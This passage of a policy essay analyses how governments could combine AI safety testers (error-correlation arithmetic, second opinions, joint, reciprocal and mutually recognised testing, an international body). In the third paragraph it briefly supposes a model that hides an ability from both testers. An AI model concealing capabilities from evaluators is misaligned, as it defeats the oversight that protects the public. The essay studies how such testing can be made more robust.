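If the two testers' errors are independent, requiring both clearances stops 1.6 more dangerous models than one tester would but holds back 8.1 more safe ones, or about five safe models delayed for each additional dangerous one stopped. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, both numbers halve and the ratio stays the same. Whether five delays are worth it depends on how long they last and how much harm the dangerous model would do. Delaying five slightly better chatbots by a week would be worth it to stop a model that could help someone start a pandemic.

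A foreign tester can add protection even if it is less accurate than the home tester. Suppose the home tester misses 20% of dangerous models and the foreign tester misses 50%, but their errors are independent. If both must clear a model, a dangerous one gets through with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. If both testers missed only 20% but their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the probability would be higher, at 0.12. A small institute that writes its own tests could therefore add more protection than a large one that repeats the home tester's.

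Adding a foreign tester makes shared errors less likely when the home tester's errors come from domestic politics or a wish to protect a national champion. The benefit is much smaller if both testers trust the same developer's tools, or if the model hides an ability from both. The American and British governments have agreed to pursue common methods and staff exchanges, which make results easier to compare but may also spread mistakes between testers.

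The calculation also assumes that the testers' judgements decide whether a developer can release its model, which isn't true of AISI or CAISI. A developer may receive one worrying report and one mild one, then quote the mild one in its system card. Without rules for handling disagreements between testers, adding a second tester can give the developer another chance of a favourable finding to publicise.

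### Ways to combine testers

The table describes several ways governments could combine testers. Some of these arrangements exist already, but others would need new laws or agreements.

| Design | Who can stop the test or report | Who can stop the release | How secrets stay safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second opinion | The developer or its home government can refuse access; the tester's own government can hold back the report | Each government, in its own market, if its law allows | The model stays on the developer's servers, and each tester keeps its own test questions |
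| Joint testing | Either government, by withdrawing or refusing to publish | Each government, as with a second opinion | The testers exchange scores and share secret tasks only by agreement |
| Reciprocal testing | Either government, by withdrawing | Each government, as with a second opinion | Visitors test at a secure site in the developer's country and take home only agreed results |
| Mutual recognition | The government that does the test | That government; others only under an exception, such as national security | Only one tester handles the model |
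| International body | Member states, unless its charter prevents this | Nobody, unless a treaty or national laws grant the power | A small vetted team sees the model, and member states see only its report |

A *second opinion* is the simplest design and the closest to AISI's present role. It adds the most protection when the foreign tester writes its own tests and doesn't see the home tester's conclusions first. Its weak point is that the home government could use its own review to delay the foreign tester's access. A multi-year agreement between the developer, its home government and the foreign tester could cap that delay, perhaps at ten days. This would give the home government time to fix weaknesses in its own systems without letting it keep an ally out indefinitely.

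Joint testing gives both governments a stake in the result. The American and British institutes agreed in 2024 to develop tests together and exchange staff (U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*), and they published joint reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 later that year. A government that dislikes a finding would have to reject a report its own experts helped write. However, if both governments have to approve every sentence, the more cautious one controls the wording. The partners can avoid this by sharing the factual sections and publishing separate conclusions. They should also keep some of their tasks separate, or the joint test may not provide a second, independent check.

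In *reciprocal testing*, each country tests the other's models. It suits countries that both have frontier developers, such as the US and China, better than it suits Britain. Each side has something to lose if the arrangement fails, which gives the other some leverage. But a harsh report could lead to retaliation, or the two governments could privately agree to soften their reports. The results would also be very sensitive, because a rival could learn from a detailed cyber test what the model can do to its networks. The two sides would probably have to begin with a few narrow tests, such as whether safeguards block help with biological weapons.

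*Mutual recognition* saves the most work, because one country accepts another's test instead of repeating it. If the developer can choose where to apply, and can try a second country after failing in the first, the system works like the "either can clear" rule in the illustration. Makers of IT products can similarly choose a country under the Common Criteria. Assigning each model to one tester, with no second attempt elsewhere, would reduce the risk to that of a single tester. Governments could reduce it further by having a second country repeat a random sample of the tests, much as Gujarat's regulator did with its pollution auditors.

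Many small countries will rely on someone else's tests whatever formal system exists. They would be safer if they compared two reports from testers with different political interests and asked for an explanation when the findings differed. They would need access to the reports, or at least a confidential summary.

An international body could reduce the influence of any one government. The nearest existing example is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose forty experts assess evidence but don't test unreleased models. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the panel has not shown its independence from either industry or states. Member states appoint the experts. The panel named Germany, Japan, Spain and the private Omidyar Network Fund as its funders but did not disclose the amounts or conditions. Tucker,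 Dignum and colleagues stress that none of this is evidence of capture.

Tucker and colleagues also compare the panel with the UN's climate panel, where governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. A similar rule at an international AI tester would give every member government, including that of the company under test, a veto over the wording. To limit such influence, they propose pooled funding, a committee that can exclude members with conflicts of interest, and a firewall between the scientific work and the UN office that supports it. They also want the panel to publish its disagreements. For a testing body, this could mean publishing a minority finding that a model is dangerous.

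If an international body replaced national testers, the world would again rely on one tester, and a mistake in its methods would affect every country. It would add more protection if it instead checked national tests and investigated conflicting results. In either role, it would need access to models. The US has most of the leading developers and rejects global control of AI, so for now the body would depend on American consent, as AISI does.
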